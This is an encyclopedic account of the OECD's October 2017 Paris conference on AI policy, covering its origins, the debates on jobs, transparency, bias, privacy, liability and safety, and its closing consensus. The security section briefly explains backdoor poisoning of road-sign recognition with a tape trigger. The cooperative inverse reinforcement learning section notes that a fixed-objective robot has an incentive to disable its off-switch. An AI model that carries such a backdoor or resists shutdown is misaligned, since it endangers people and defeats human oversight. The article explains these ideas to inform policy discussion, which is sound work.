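# The OECD's October 2017 conference "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies"

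## What was the conference, and why did the OECD hold it?

On 26 and 27 October 2017 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies based in Paris, held a conference there on public policy for artificial intelligence (AI), titled "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies". Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications co-organised it (*Holding International Conferences on AI (Jointly Organized by OECD and MIC)*, 2017). Government officials, companies, academic researchers, trade unions and civil society groups attended, and more than 40 people spoke. The discussions covered the state of AI research, jobs, transparency, discrimination, privacy and legal liability. The OECD published a summary in August 2018 and adopted a Recommendation on AI in 2019.

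### Sessions and surviving records

Accounts by attendees are the main source for the order of the sessions. The fullest is *Why intelligent machines also need smart policies*, a November 2017 blog post by Nicolas Zahn, a former consultant to the OECD's digital government team. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, gave the opening remarks, and the first session was an overview of AI research based on the OECD's own *Digital Economy Outlook*. Governments described their situation and plans, with Asian, Nordic and Baltic states prominent, and companies presented how they were using AI. Zahn then describes discussions of policy fields ranging from education and labour markets to liability and competition law. The post is partly arranged by theme, so the order of events in the middle is less certain than at the beginning and the end.

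Mark Keese of the OECD moderated the panel on jobs and skills, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the labour market* (2017). Its five speakers came from Facebook's virtual-reality company Oculus, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the union federation UNI Global Union, the US National Academies and the International Transport Forum. This mix was typical of the conference. CSISAC (2017), the council that represents civil society at the OECD, reports that a session on transparency, oversight and ethics included Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, and Konstantinos Karachalios, who ran the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE. In the closing session, CSISAC spoke alongside business, the unions and the internet's technical community, and the OECD's Deputy Secretary-General, Douglas Frantz, summed up.

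The official record is the OECD's *AI* (2018), a 33-page conference summary published on 2 August 2018 as No. 270 of the OECD Digital Economy Papers. The abstract reports the main themes and a "broad agreement" that the rapid development of AI called for national and international policy frameworks involving all stakeholders, but it does not name any speakers. Accounts of what individuals said and how the two days unfolded come from participants' reports and material from the speakers. These sources include Zahn, CSISAC and the text of the opening speech, Kasparov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Later work also draws on a few presentations. For example, an OECD book cites one speaker's slides on liability for machine-made decisions.

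None of these is a transcript, and their writers were not neutral. CSISAC went to Paris wanting the OECD to write a policy framework for AI, and its report gives a lot of space to the speakers it agreed with. Zahn had worked for the OECD. The two accounts match well where they overlap. Both report a closing consensus in favour of a wider dialogue and an interest in "human-centred AI", the conference's common phrase for AI that serves people and stays under their direction. A remark that only one of them reports is weaker evidence.

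### The OECD and its committees

The OECD has no power to legislate for its members. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, briefing its advisers on AI, described it as a forum where governments exchange views and information on economic questions, and repeated its nickname, the world's largest think tank. A permanent staff, the secretariat, gathers data, compares national policies and drafts reports. Committees of government delegates decide what the staff should work on. The Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP), since renamed the Digital Policy Committee, was the relevant one for AI.

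Some of this work leads to a Recommendation, a standard adopted by the OECD Council, the governing body of member states. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it are expected to follow it. Producing one is slow because each stage requires consent. The secretariat proposes it, the committee's delegates agree that drafting may start, and the text goes to the Council only after the committee approves it. A conference has no formal role in this procedure, but it can show delegates that a subject is ready for a standard and that outside groups would accept a common text, which is a good reason for a secretariat to hold one.

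Four stakeholder committees advise the OECD from outside government. BIAC represents business, TUAC trade unions, CSISAC civil society and ITAC the internet technical community. They have no vote on a Recommendation, but they had seats in the closing session in Paris, where CSISAC asked for an AI framework similar to the OECD Privacy Guidelines. Those guidelines date from 1980 and are the OECD's best-known standard in digital policy. They were also part of the OECD's appeal as a venue, since the Japanese government had already taken them as a model for AI.

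### From Takamatsu to Paris

The conference's origins go back to 2016, when Japan held the presidency of the Group of Seven (G7). On 29 and 30 April, Japan hosted the G7 ministers responsible for information and communication technology (ICT) in Takamatsu, the first G7 meeting of its kind in about twenty years. Two weeks beforehand, The Japan Times (2016) reported that Japan's communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, would present eight principles for AI research and call for deeper discussion involving bodies such as the OECD.

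Japan handed out a one-page paper, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. It concerned "AI to be networked", meaning systems that connect to the internet or to one another. It proposed that developers should be able to explain and verify how such a system behaves (transparency), that humans should be able to control it, and that it should help users and give them choices. It also covered security, physical safety, privacy, respect for human dignity and autonomy, and developers' accountability to users and other stakeholders. Japan proposed to work these principles into an international guideline, with reference to the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy and security.

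The ministers did not adopt them, and their joint declaration (G7, 2016) contains no AI principles. In it, the ministers listed AI with 5G and robotics among several emerging technologies whose research they would encourage, and said they planned to take the "broader societal and economic implications" of such technologies into account. Japan's own press release, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016), uses "we agreed" for the Internet of Things and data localisation, but "Japan proposed" for AI. Japan proposed studying the social and economic impacts of networked AI with international organisations, and linking the study to a discussion of possible principles. Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, attended as an observer.

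Seven months later, the OECD took up the subject itself at its Technology Foresight Forum, a short meeting that CDEP held every two years for outside experts to brief delegates on a new technology. Earlier forums had covered cloud computing, big data and the Internet of Things. According to the event's page, members chose AI for 2016 "with strong support" from the Japanese ministry (OECD (2016)). The Forum took place on 17 November 2016 and lasted half a day. Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, one of the speakers, reported to the ministry's advisers that some people had to stand, though the event usually had empty seats (平野 (2016), *OECD (経済協力開発機構) 技術予測フォーラム 報告*).

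The OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017) already covers much of what the 2017 conference would discuss. Transparency was among the strongest themes, and forum participants wanted people to be able to find out what an AI system had inferred about them and to challenge it. Some doubted that this was possible once the code became too complex for humans to read, and preferred to speak of "explainability" or "reasonable transparency". Researchers proposed "ethics by design", in which developers build a society's rules into a system from the start. Others asked how that could work across borders when ethics and law are largely national. Forecasts for employment varied enormously. Participants worried more that a few companies and governments with the data and the money might collect most of the gains. On liability, they held that AI could not usefully be made a legal person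 or bear responsibility for its decisions.

Several participants at the Forum said that policy makers should bring stakeholders together on the social, economic, ethical and legal issues, and they encouraged the OECD to develop general AI guidelines. Some also suggested prohibiting certain applications, such as autonomous weapons. Hirano presented Japan's eight principles and told the delegates that the G7 countries had agreed at Takamatsu with Takaichi's proposal to convene stakeholders and formulate principles. Ministers may well have agreed to this in discussion, but the Takamatsu declaration does not record it.

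Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's digital economy division, closed the Forum by setting out a timetable. The OECD would do analytical work on AI in 2017 and convene a "multi-stakeholder discussion" that September. If CDEP's members agreed, it could then consider guidance or a draft Council Recommendation during 2018. The October 2017 conference was almost certainly this discussion, held a month late. If so, the secretariat had a possible Recommendation in mind before it invited any speakers, although the decision was up to the delegates.

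In January 2017 the OECD launched Going Digital, a two-year project on digital change that ran across the whole organisation. The AI conference became part of it, which widened the conference's remit beyond the ICT policy that CDEP handled to include employment, education and public administration. Japan, meanwhile, kept working on its principles. Its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications held an international forum in Tokyo on 13 and 14 March 2017 with the stated aim of advancing discussion at the G7 and the OECD. By the ministry's account, the prevailing view there was that non-binding rules suited AI better than regulation. In July a ministry advisory body finished draft guidelines for AI developers, which Tsuchiya (2018), in slides for a United Nations forum on the information society, described as prepared for international discussions such as those at the G7 and OECD. Japan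 therefore already had a draft text when it co-hosted the autumn conference, where other governments and stakeholders would discuss whether they wanted one. The day before the conference, Japan also held a Franco-Japanese symposium on AI in Paris, which appears in the ministry's review of AI discussions abroad, *国際的な議論及び海外の議論の動向* (2017).

### Frantz's stated purpose and the G7 "mandate"

Two days before the conference opened, the OECD published *Artificial intelligence*, an article by its Deputy Secretary-General (Frantz, 2017). Frantz wrote that the conference was meant to inform the OECD's future work and to begin a broad engagement with policy makers, researchers and the public sector. Frantz warned equally against promising too much of AI and "hyping the fear factor", and assumed that nobody could or should stop the technology. Frantz left open what framework would promote its ethical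 development and guard against abuse.

Frantz's most specific idea in the article was that safeguards may have to become part of the design process, because AI is so complex that they will otherwise never keep pace with its development. This is close to the "ethics by design" of the 2016 Forum, but the researchers there were concerned with respect for people and for cultural differences, while Frantz was concerned with speed. If safeguards belong in the design, the companies that design AI will write many of them, an awkward consequence that Frantz partly addressed. He accordingly gave industry "a vital role" in creating guidelines, but wrote that accountability, transparency, privacy and the prevention of discrimination are too important to leave to commercial enterprises, however well-meaning. Frantz did not say how governments would check safeguards that companies had built into their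 own systems.

In the article, Frantz also cited a mandate for the conference, writing that "the G7 Declaration mandated the OECD to help ensure" an open and informed dialogue that would raise awareness of the need for a human-centric approach to AI. The declaration came from the meeting of G7 ICT and industry ministers in Turin on 26 September 2017, a month before the conference.

The ministers' own words are weaker than Frantz's paraphrase. The G7 (2017) declaration has one paragraph on AI, in which the ministers share a "vision of human-centric A.I." and say that all stakeholders have a role in exchanging views. It gives the OECD no task. Frantz was paraphrasing the second annex, where the G7 (2017) ministers wrote, "We will play our role to make sure that" such a dialogue takes place. Frantz assigned the OECD a task that the ministers had set themselves. In the next sentence, the ministers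 look forward to more dialogue and to a better understanding of AI cooperation, "supported by the OECD". An official seeking political backing could reasonably cite that sentence because it welcomes the OECD's help, but it expresses a hope rather than an instruction, and the word "mandate" does not appear in the annex.

The chronology also doesn't fit a mandate. Carblanc had announced the multi-stakeholder discussion ten months before the ministers met in Turin, and a meeting with more than 40 speakers takes longer than four weeks to arrange. Karine Perset, an economist in Carblanc's division, gave a different account in December 2017. She told a panel at the Internet Governance Forum in Geneva that the OECD had started its dialogue on AI under Japan's leadership, as Saez (2018) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE*. The Japanese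 ministry had co-organised the event, so she was probably speaking partly out of courtesy. Still, the documents from 2016 support her account. Japan brought the principles to Takamatsu, backed AI as the Forum's theme and then co-hosted the conference. The Turin text gave political encouragement to a meeting that was already in preparation.

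## What did speakers say AI could do, and what would it do to jobs?

### Kasparov's opening argument

Garry Kasparov opened the conference by saying that machines were taking over people's work, and that this was good news. Machines had first replaced farm animals and manual labourers, then moved into manufacturing and simple calculation, and had now reached the service and white-collar professions. He argued that in the past, technology had destroyed jobs and disrupted industries before it created new jobs that nobody had imagined.

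Garry Kasparov drew on his own career. As world chess champion he played IBM's Deep Blue twice, winning in 1996 and losing in 1997, and he called himself perhaps the first knowledge worker to have his job threatened by a machine. The defeat was painful, but he came to see it as a human achievement, because people had built the computer and would benefit from what they had learned. He said the era of human versus machine was ending and that of "human PLUS intelligent machine" could begin. He saw even the smartest algorithm as a tool that would make people smarter, as older tools had made them stronger and faster.

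Mari Kiviniemi, an OECD Deputy Secretary-General, gave a better example of this than chess at the World Policy Conference on 4 November, a week after the Paris meeting. Kiviniemi (2017) reported error rates for detecting breast cancer of 3.5% for pathologists alone, 7.5% for machines alone and 0.5% for pathologists working with deep-learning algorithms. The machines made more errors than the pathologists, but adding them removed most of the pathologists' errors, which suggests that people and software were making different mistakes. The figures are less useful for understanding cases like chess, where machines have become much better than any person.

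Kasparov also claimed that slowing the technology down would make things worse, because it would "only make it easier for our machines to surpass us". He reasoned that machines will keep taking over routine tasks, so people need a constant supply of non-routine ones, which come from ambitious new ventures. This argument assumes that a slowdown would hinder the invention of new work while automation continued, and Kasparov didn't explain why that would happen. He also asserted, without argument, that no machine can ever do the job of thinking up new directions for AI.

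He was more cautious about the consequences. He admitted nobody knew who would be responsible for a robot's actions, or what a richer and safer society would look like without millions of human jobs, but he thought this uncertainty was no reason to stop. Joanna Bryson, the AI researcher from Bath, also rejected the idea of a race against machines, but she concluded, according to CSISAC's report, that people should extend ethics to data systems, as they had to the environment, so that the systems they built would be safe.

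### The state of research and its uses

When speakers in Paris discussed AI, they mostly meant machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. They were especially interested in deep learning, which does this with very large networks of simple calculations. Glance (2017), in *What should governments be doing about the rise of artificial intelligence?*, reported that speakers attributed its success to the large amounts of data and cheap processing power that companies now had.

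Deep Blue had instead relied on brute force, looking six or more steps ahead and calculating 330 million positions per second, according to *The technical landscape*, a chapter of a later OECD book on AI. The chapter contrasts this with AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that Google's sister company DeepMind described in 2017. Its developers gave it the rules and let it play against itself, starting with random moves. Within 40 days it surpassed every earlier version of AlphaGo, including the one that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero was already a partial exception to what speakers said about data, since it used no records of human games. But a program can generate as many games of Go as it needs, which it can't do with medical records or traffic.

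The first session drew on the OECD's 2017 *Digital Economy Outlook*, which distinguished narrow AI from artificial general intelligence. Narrow AI carries out a specific problem-solving or reasoning task, and the *Outlook* put every existing system, including AlphaGo, in this class. Artificial general intelligence was hypothetical. It would apply what it had learned in one kind of mental work to another, as people do, and could cope with unexpected events in complex environments. The *Outlook* reported that experts' views on it varied widely and that it might arrive "sometime during the 21st century".

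In an account of the conference, Glance wrote that the applications with the most impact were examples of pattern recognition, not general intelligence. TUAC (2017), the trade unions' briefing on the conference, judged that general AI was still "far away" and that no system had flexible cognition or could make inferences. These were their own assessments, not attributed to particular speakers. Zahn reported that speakers from universities and companies emphasised that AI was at an early stage and, for now, mostly helped people with their work instead of replacing them. Companies' own examples showed systems struggling with practical problems, such as understanding what a user wanted or interpreting a self-driving vehicle's surroundings. Government presentations were more visionary, and some companies responded by warning against making policy for science fiction.

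According to the OECD abstract, speakers presented uses of AI ranging from scientific discovery and satellite data analysis to music creation. *AI applications*, another chapter of the later OECD book, takes examples from two of the presentations on satellite data. Roeland's gave the European Commission's perspective on Earth observation, and Cooke's covered Digital Earth Australia, a government programme that makes satellite images usable for tracking changes in land and water. The chapter places both under farming, where image-recognition software can monitor the health of crops and soil over large areas, and more satellite data has improved this monitoring.

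The same chapter cites a third presentation, Webb's "Machine Learning in Action", as its source for a motion sensor that hangs on a cow's neck and monitors the animal's health. Its makers built it with TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning software, and the OECD used it to show how open-source tools could lower farmers' costs. The sensor is a good example of the AI systems that companies could sell in 2017, which were much narrower in scope than Kasparov's comparison of AI with steam power and electricity suggests.

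For science, the chapter relies on other OECD work, not on the Paris presentations. One of its examples of scientific discovery at the time is KnIT, an IBM prototype that mined published papers for facts, linked them in a network and reasoned over it to produce new hypotheses. It identified new kinases (enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules) that act on a tumour-suppressing protein. The software produced candidates for researchers to test, which fits the conference's view of AI as an aid to skilled people.

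### Machines that learn people's preferences

According to Zahn's summary, researchers at the conference also criticised developers for designing AI systems to optimise a given objective, rather than to produce results in line with people's wellbeing. The proposed remedy was a technique called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system learns people's preferences by observing how they react to different outcomes.

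Zahn does not name the speaker who proposed the technique. It came from Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley. In *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, slides for a workshop earlier that year, Russell (2017) presented it as joint work with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and others.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes down a reward, a score for each outcome, and the machine learns behaviour that earns a high score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes someone's behaviour and works out which reward would best explain it. The cooperative version is a game in which a person and a robot share one reward. The person knows the reward and usually acts accordingly, but the robot has to maximise it without knowing what it is.

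The robot therefore starts with a range of guesses about what the person wants, each with a probability. Whenever the person does something, it updates them by Bayes' rule, where θ stands for one possible set of preferences:

P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ) × P(θ)

A guess becomes more probable if it would have made the observed behaviour likely. The robot then chooses the action with the highest expected reward across the remaining guesses.

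Suppose a household robot has to bring someone a drink and estimates that tea and coffee are equally likely to be right. For both the person and the robot, the right drink is worth 10 points, the wrong one is worth −10, and a question is worth −3 because it is a nuisance. Guessing has an expected value of zero. Asking leads to the right drink and is worth 10 − 3 = 7, so the robot should ask. Now suppose the person takes down the teapot before the robot asks. If people who want tea do this nine times in ten and people who want coffee do it one time in ten, the probability of tea rises to 90%. Bringing tea is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, more than the 7 for asking, so the robot should bring tea without asking.

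The person's behaviour changes too. Someone who knows the robot is watching has a reason to take the teapot down early and in plain view, even before they need it. According to Russell's slides, the robot has an incentive to ask questions first, and the person has an incentive to teach.

The same uncertainty affects whether people can turn a machine off. A robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its off-switch, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. In another set of slides, Russell argues that a robot uncertain about the true objective does best by letting a person switch it off, because the person will do so only if that leads to a better outcome by the person's own standard, which is also the robot's.

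The method depends on a good model of how people behave. If coffee drinkers often take down the teapot to water the plants, the robot in the example will keep bringing them tea they don't want. People also act against their own interests, so a system that learns from a smoker's behaviour may conclude that the smoker should have more cigarettes. Zahn's summary treats wellbeing and preferences as the same thing, but satisfying the smoker's preference for cigarettes would harm the smoker's wellbeing. The basic game also includes only one person, whereas the governments in Paris had to consider whole populations with conflicting preferences.

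### The jobs session

Kasparov's optimism about work relied on history repeating itself. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and the future of work and skills* (2017), published the day before the conference, observed that different technologies often have similar effects on jobs and skills across an economy, and asked whether this would be true of AI. The five speakers in the session on jobs and skills gave conflicting answers. Mark Keese, the moderator, set aside the fear that humanity would invent itself out of existence and asked about the more immediate risk of "inventing ourselves out of work".

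Stuart Elliott of the US National Academies was the most pessimistic. His evidence came from *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, a study the OECD published in 2017. Elliott worked with a group of AI experts to estimate how well existing technology could answer the literacy and numeracy questions in the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC). He then compared the technology's estimated level with that of adults who had taken the test. According to the OECD's account of the session, only 11% of adults were above the level that AI was close to reproducing. Elliott accepted that AI could not yet do some things, but pointed out that many people couldn't do them either.

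The 11% figure rests on an estimate of how well computers could answer the test questions, and it covers only reading and arithmetic, which are just part of most jobs. A nurse or an electrician whose literacy is no better than a computer's still has skills that the test does not measure. But the study does undermine the assumption that displaced workers can easily move to work requiring better reading and mathematics, since a machine may be close to that level too.

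Frank Levy, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought attention to AI's long-term potential was distracting people from what was already happening. Technology had already affected low- and mid-skilled occupations with a lot of repetitive work, and people in them still ran the highest risk of losing their jobs. In many countries, the shares of high-skilled and low-skilled jobs had grown while the share of routine jobs in the middle had shrunk. Levy expected such upheaval to provoke severe political reactions, and thought AI's adoption would largely depend on them.

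Christina Colclough of UNI Global Union also argued that nothing about how or when AI would arrive was inevitable. She warned against "technological determinism" and urged employers and unions to agree on the future they wanted. She called for negotiation early enough to avoid the backlash Levy predicted. In the closing session, the unions' representative, Anna Byhovskaya of TUAC, also linked skills to equality among workers.

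Young Tae Kim, who headed the International Transport Forum, argued that people tended to focus on the jobs that technology destroys and overlook those it creates. James Hairston, head of public policy at Facebook's Oculus, added that AI complements workers as well as replacing them, and that it could help raise productivity as populations age. He thought this would require governments to invest in skills and make it easier for workers to move between jobs, and noted that neither was a new policy challenge.

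Elliott agreed with Hairston about investing in skills but doubted that it would be enough. He knew of no large-scale education policy that had lifted even half of all adults, let alone 80%, past the level computers had already reached. If Elliott was right, governments would need new ways to improve adults' skills, or would need to combine training with social protection and negotiation between employers and unions. Zahn noted that education systems take much longer to change than technology does.

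The OECD's leadership sided with the optimists. At the World Policy Conference, Kiviniemi described the fears about work as "a little bit exaggerated". The OECD estimated that, on average, 14% of jobs had a high risk of having most of their tasks automated, and that the mix of tasks was likely to change profoundly in another 32%. She added that social attitudes limit what employers actually automate, and that new technology creates occupations nobody foresaw, such as blogging. Kiviniemi's 14% is a share of jobs, based on their tasks, while Elliott's 11% is a share of adults, based on their test scores. Both figures can be true if most jobs need more than literacy and numeracy, but then the effect on jobs depends heavily on how good AI becomes at other skills.

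The OECD's later work on AI capabilities has moved towards that question. At its *Artificial Intelligence in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills Conference 2024*, it previewed a scale for social interaction, an ability that Elliott's literacy and numeracy questions had not covered. The scale is part of a planned set of AI Capability Indicators, which describe what AI can and cannot do in different areas of human performance. The OECD scheduled the full set for spring 2025. Elliott later joined the OECD, which has listed him as a senior analyst among the speakers at one of its events.

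## What safeguards did participants ask for, and where did they disagree?

Unlike the argument about jobs, which was mostly about forecasts, the argument about safeguards also concerned systems already in use, such as software that helps American judges decide sentences. The abstract of the OECD's conference summary lists transparency and oversight, algorithmic discrimination and privacy abuses as key concerns, along with new questions of liability, security and safety. More detail comes from attendees' accounts and from the OECD's 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, whose fourth chapter cites several of the Paris talks. The chapter also draws on later research, so it is evidence of what people said in Paris only where it cites a talk or the conference summary.

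### Transparency and oversight

Glance wrote that nobody could know how the sentencing software had reached a decision or which factors in the data had mattered most. A legal challenge to one sentence involving the software failed. The courts considered its outputs transparent enough and thought that further details of how it worked should stay secret. A court can order disclosure, but that won't make a network of millions of numbers readable.

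In the closing session in Paris, Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, spoke for civil society and presented transparency as a way to secure democratic accountability. He had pressed the OECD on this subject for years. At an OECD forum in Tokyo, he urged member countries to endorse "algorithmic transparency", which CSISAC (2014) defined as the principle that organisations should make public the data processes that affect individuals. A year later, at UNESCO, he called knowledge of the algorithm "a fundamental right, a human right", as EPIC (2015) reported. The internet technical community's representative was more reserved, and said in the closing session that open access could not always be granted.

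Participants may have meant different things by "transparency". In its book, the OECD notes that policy makers usually want to know how a decision is made, who takes part and which factors count. Technologists want to understand how a system was developed and trained, which usually doesn't require sharing code or data. Publishing code can expose trade secrets or users' information, and it often explains little about a complex system.

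Statistics and explanations offer other ways to check a system. Statistics can show that a bank's software approves more men than women with similar finances, but not why it rejected a particular applicant. An explanation can show this by listing the main factors or by showing whether a change in one of them would have reversed the decision. Designers generally have to plan for explanations from the start, and a model simple enough to explain may be less accurate. A right to an explanation would meet much of Rotenberg's concern without requiring anyone to publish code. It would still fall short of the principle he put forward in 2014, because only the applicant would receive the explanation.

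### Discrimination

The AI researcher Joanna Bryson had already shown that the data used for machine learning contain biases about race and gender. Saez reported that Bryson told a panel in Geneva two months after the conference that machine learning absorbs people's sexism and racism because it exploits what they have already searched for and done. This fits her argument in Paris that people should extend ethics to data systems, since if the prejudice comes from people, the people who build the systems are responsible for dealing with it.

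Deleting race or gender from the data is not enough, because other details, such as a person's address or shopping history, can stand in for them. To find these substitutes, a company may have to collect the information on race and gender that privacy rules discourage it from holding.

Fairness also has several definitions, and they conflict. Suppose a program predicts which defendants will reoffend in two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will. In both groups, the program flags 80% of the future reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. It therefore flags 50 people in group A, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 people in group B, 4 of them wrongly. This means it wrongly flags 20% of the people in group A who will not reoffend (10 out of 50), but only 5% of those in group B (4 out of 80).

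A flag is equally reliable for both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged. As long as the groups' reoffending rates differ and the program makes mistakes, its developers can't equalise all of these rates. The OECD concludes in the book that policy should guide such choices. In the surviving accounts of the conference, participants generally agree that bias is a problem but don't debate which kind of fairness the law should require.

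### Privacy

Many participants saw data as the main driver of AI and the area most in need of government regulation, according to Glance. They could start from the OECD's own Privacy Guidelines, under which an organisation should limit the personal data it collects, specify what the data are for and not use them for something else. These principles are in tension with machine learning, because more data usually make a system more accurate, and its developers often can't predict what patterns it will find or what those patterns will be useful for.

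Citing the conference summary, the OECD reports that companies found it hard to reconcile these principles with the speed at which AI obtains, analyses and uses data. The Guidelines also apply only to personal data, which has become harder to distinguish from other data. In 2007, researchers identified individual Netflix customers and their full rental histories by matching supposedly anonymous film-rental records with reviews on the film website IMDb.

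This complicates Rotenberg's proposal, since he wanted to model an AI framework on the guidelines that companies were struggling to follow. He could fairly have replied that limits on data collection are supposed to inconvenience those who collect it. Another speaker, Neppel, suggested software agents that would use a person's preferences to negotiate data sharing with other AI systems on that person's behalf. Such an agent would have to hold a great deal of information about its user, so people would need strong guarantees about who controlled it.

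### Security and safety

Glance described a security problem in which an attacker adds doctored pictures to the training data from which a car's software learns to read road signs. The software then works normally, except that it misreads any sign with a piece of silver tape on it. Ordinary testing would probably miss the flaw, because the testers don't know which mark to try. Attackers can also fool some systems without touching the training data, by changing an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice.

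Zahn reported that speakers thought existing policy frameworks for safety, security and privacy contained useful concepts but needed adapting. Product safety rules, for example, mostly deal with finished hardware, whereas some AI products keep learning after customers buy them.

### Liability for products that learn

Borges, Ingels and Freeman gave talks on who should pay when such a product does harm. An invented case shows the difficulty. A family buys a robot mower that stops at every obstacle and learns from its owner's corrections. The owner keeps restarting it when it stops for fallen twigs, and over the summer it learns to drive over anything low and still. In September it injures a neighbour's child lying in the grass. No part has failed, and the manufacturer tested the mower carefully but did not foresee what it would learn in this garden.

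Under fault-based liability, the child's parents have to show that someone was careless, which may be impossible. Erdélyi argued in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* that existing liability law cannot assign responsibility when the harmful conduct or the harm was unforeseeable.

The European Product Liability Directive of 1985 already partly addressed such cases. It makes producers strictly liable, even without negligence, if a defective product harms a consumer. But the parents still have to prove a defect, and the mower would have stopped for the child on the day it was sold. The manufacturer may also have a defence. *Development risks defence in the digital age* explains that producers escape liability if they prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect. It is not enough that the manufacturer itself did not foresee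 it. Since researchers have long known that learning systems can pick up bad habits, a court might well reject the defence. The parents could therefore win, but neither side could be confident of the outcome.

Ingels spoke about this directive, which the European Commission was then reviewing. The OECD cites the talk as its source for the Commission's preliminary view that the model was broadly appropriate. Freeman expected different types of AI to need different policy responses, which is sensible because a mower and a medical diagnosis program have little in common.

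Borges's talk addressed gaps in the law on machine-made decisions. The OECD cites it when discussing proposals to make manufacturers of driverless cars strictly liable because they control the risk. A passenger in such a car can't be at fault, and legal experts thought that even holding the car's registered keeper liable wouldn't work, because the keeper can't control the risk either. The same reasoning gives a less clear result for the mower, because the manufacturer decided what it could learn but the owner taught it.

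Another option was for insurers to classify driverless vehicles by risk and cover the damage they cause. This would get money to victims sooner. However, someone would still have to decide who pays the premiums, and insurers would have little accident data for a new product. Glance found "no real conclusions" on liability, only an expectation that carmakers would be liable.

The European Union has since changed its law to deal with cases like the mower. Its 2024 product liability directive makes continued learning one of the criteria for judging whether a product is defective, although its coverage of the subject is limited, according to *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* (Izquierdo Grau, 2026).

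### Rules for present technology or a wider framework?

The company speakers who warned against making policy for science fiction did not oppose all rules, but they wanted policy makers to concentrate on what the technology could actually do. A law aimed at imagined machines could burden useful products while missing the harms that real ones were causing. Detailed requirements also cost small firms more than large ones, relative to their size. Saez reported that Microsoft's Carolyn Nguyen made a related case at the Geneva panel in December. She wanted practical principles that engineers could turn into guidelines by sharing what had worked, instead of high-level ones.

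The weakness of this position is that governments already had plenty to regulate, including sentencing software and biased training data. The company speakers also may not represent business as a whole. BIAC, the business committee, took part in the closing session, but CSISAC does not report what it said.

The trade unions thought regulation was failing to keep up. In its briefing, TUAC asked the OECD to work on ethical and operational standards, governance frameworks and "regulatory parameters" for AI. It also wanted "just transition" terms, which unions had developed for climate policy on the principle that workers and regions should not bear the harm from a change that benefits everyone else. Applied to AI, the principle would cover job losses, regional decline, weaker rights at work and decisions taken without workers' involvement. To support these requests, TUAC argued that the public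 would not accept radical disruption "led by a few". In the closing session, Anna Byhovskaya therefore raised market concentration, data ownership and business models, which better-designed algorithms would not change.

Rotenberg argued for a general framework partly because companies and governments were deploying AI ever faster, the OECD had already worked on the subject and several policy projects were under way. A common text could keep these projects consistent with one another. The Privacy Guidelines were an attractive precedent because their principles on data did not depend on any particular machine. This also partly answers the companies' worry about regulating machines that do not exist. However, principles broad enough to last might be too vague to settle a case like the mower's.

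ITAC, the technical committee, favoured standards and certification for algorithms, and linked them to whether intellectual property law could adapt. It also wanted developers to build values into the design of their systems. Unlike publication, certification lets an independent examiner inspect a system without revealing its secrets to competitors. By December the engineers' association IEEE had 13 working groups on subjects such as transparency and data privacy. But a certificate describes a product at the time of the test, and a product that passes could fail later.

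The four committees' positions overlapped. CSISAC saw many of its own views in Byhovskaya's remarks. It also counted IEEE's Konstantinos Karachalios as a voice for civil society, although he later represented the technical community on the OECD's 2018 expert group. Standards, principles and laws can also work together. The main dispute was over how much governments should require and how much they should leave to the companies and engineers who build the systems.

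### The Future of Life Institute's principles and long-term risk

Zahn mentions the AI principles of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, as one of several concrete proposals presented in Paris, but does not say who presented them. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) describes how the institute compiled a long list of views on managing AI and distilled it into draft principles. Researchers and industry leaders agreed on 23 of them at a meeting in California in January 2017, according to CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre that took part. Many deal with matters that the Paris speakers also raised, such as transparency, privacy and human control. Five concern the longer term, including one on strict control of systems that improve themselves.

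Long-term risk seems to have received little attention otherwise. The moderator of the jobs session, the trade unions and company speakers all put nearer-term problems first. Kiviniemi recalled a week later that the future of work had been "very high on the agenda". The OECD's abstract does not list loss of control over advanced AI among the main concerns. Speakers may have said more about it than these accounts show, but none of the four stakeholder committees is recorded as making it a priority. Researchers came closest when they proposed machines that learn people's preferences.

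### What the closing session agreed

Summing up the conference, Douglas Frantz found a "consensus on the need for a broad base conversation with many stakeholders". According to CSISAC, the chair, whom it does not name, went further and identified the OECD as the right forum for developing a policy framework. CSISAC wanted such a framework and welcomed the remark. The chair's remark is weaker evidence of agreement among participants than Frantz's statement, because it was one person's judgement and only CSISAC reports it.

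Zahn saw an "astonishing amount of consensus", but it was about the next step, a global dialogue on policies that would encourage innovation and protect rights. Participants wanted action to follow the talk, and saw the coming years as critical because technical choices would later become hard to reverse. They also accepted that no single approach would suit every country. Glance noticed only an "implied agreement" that governments should enable beneficial uses of AI while limiting the risks from personal data.

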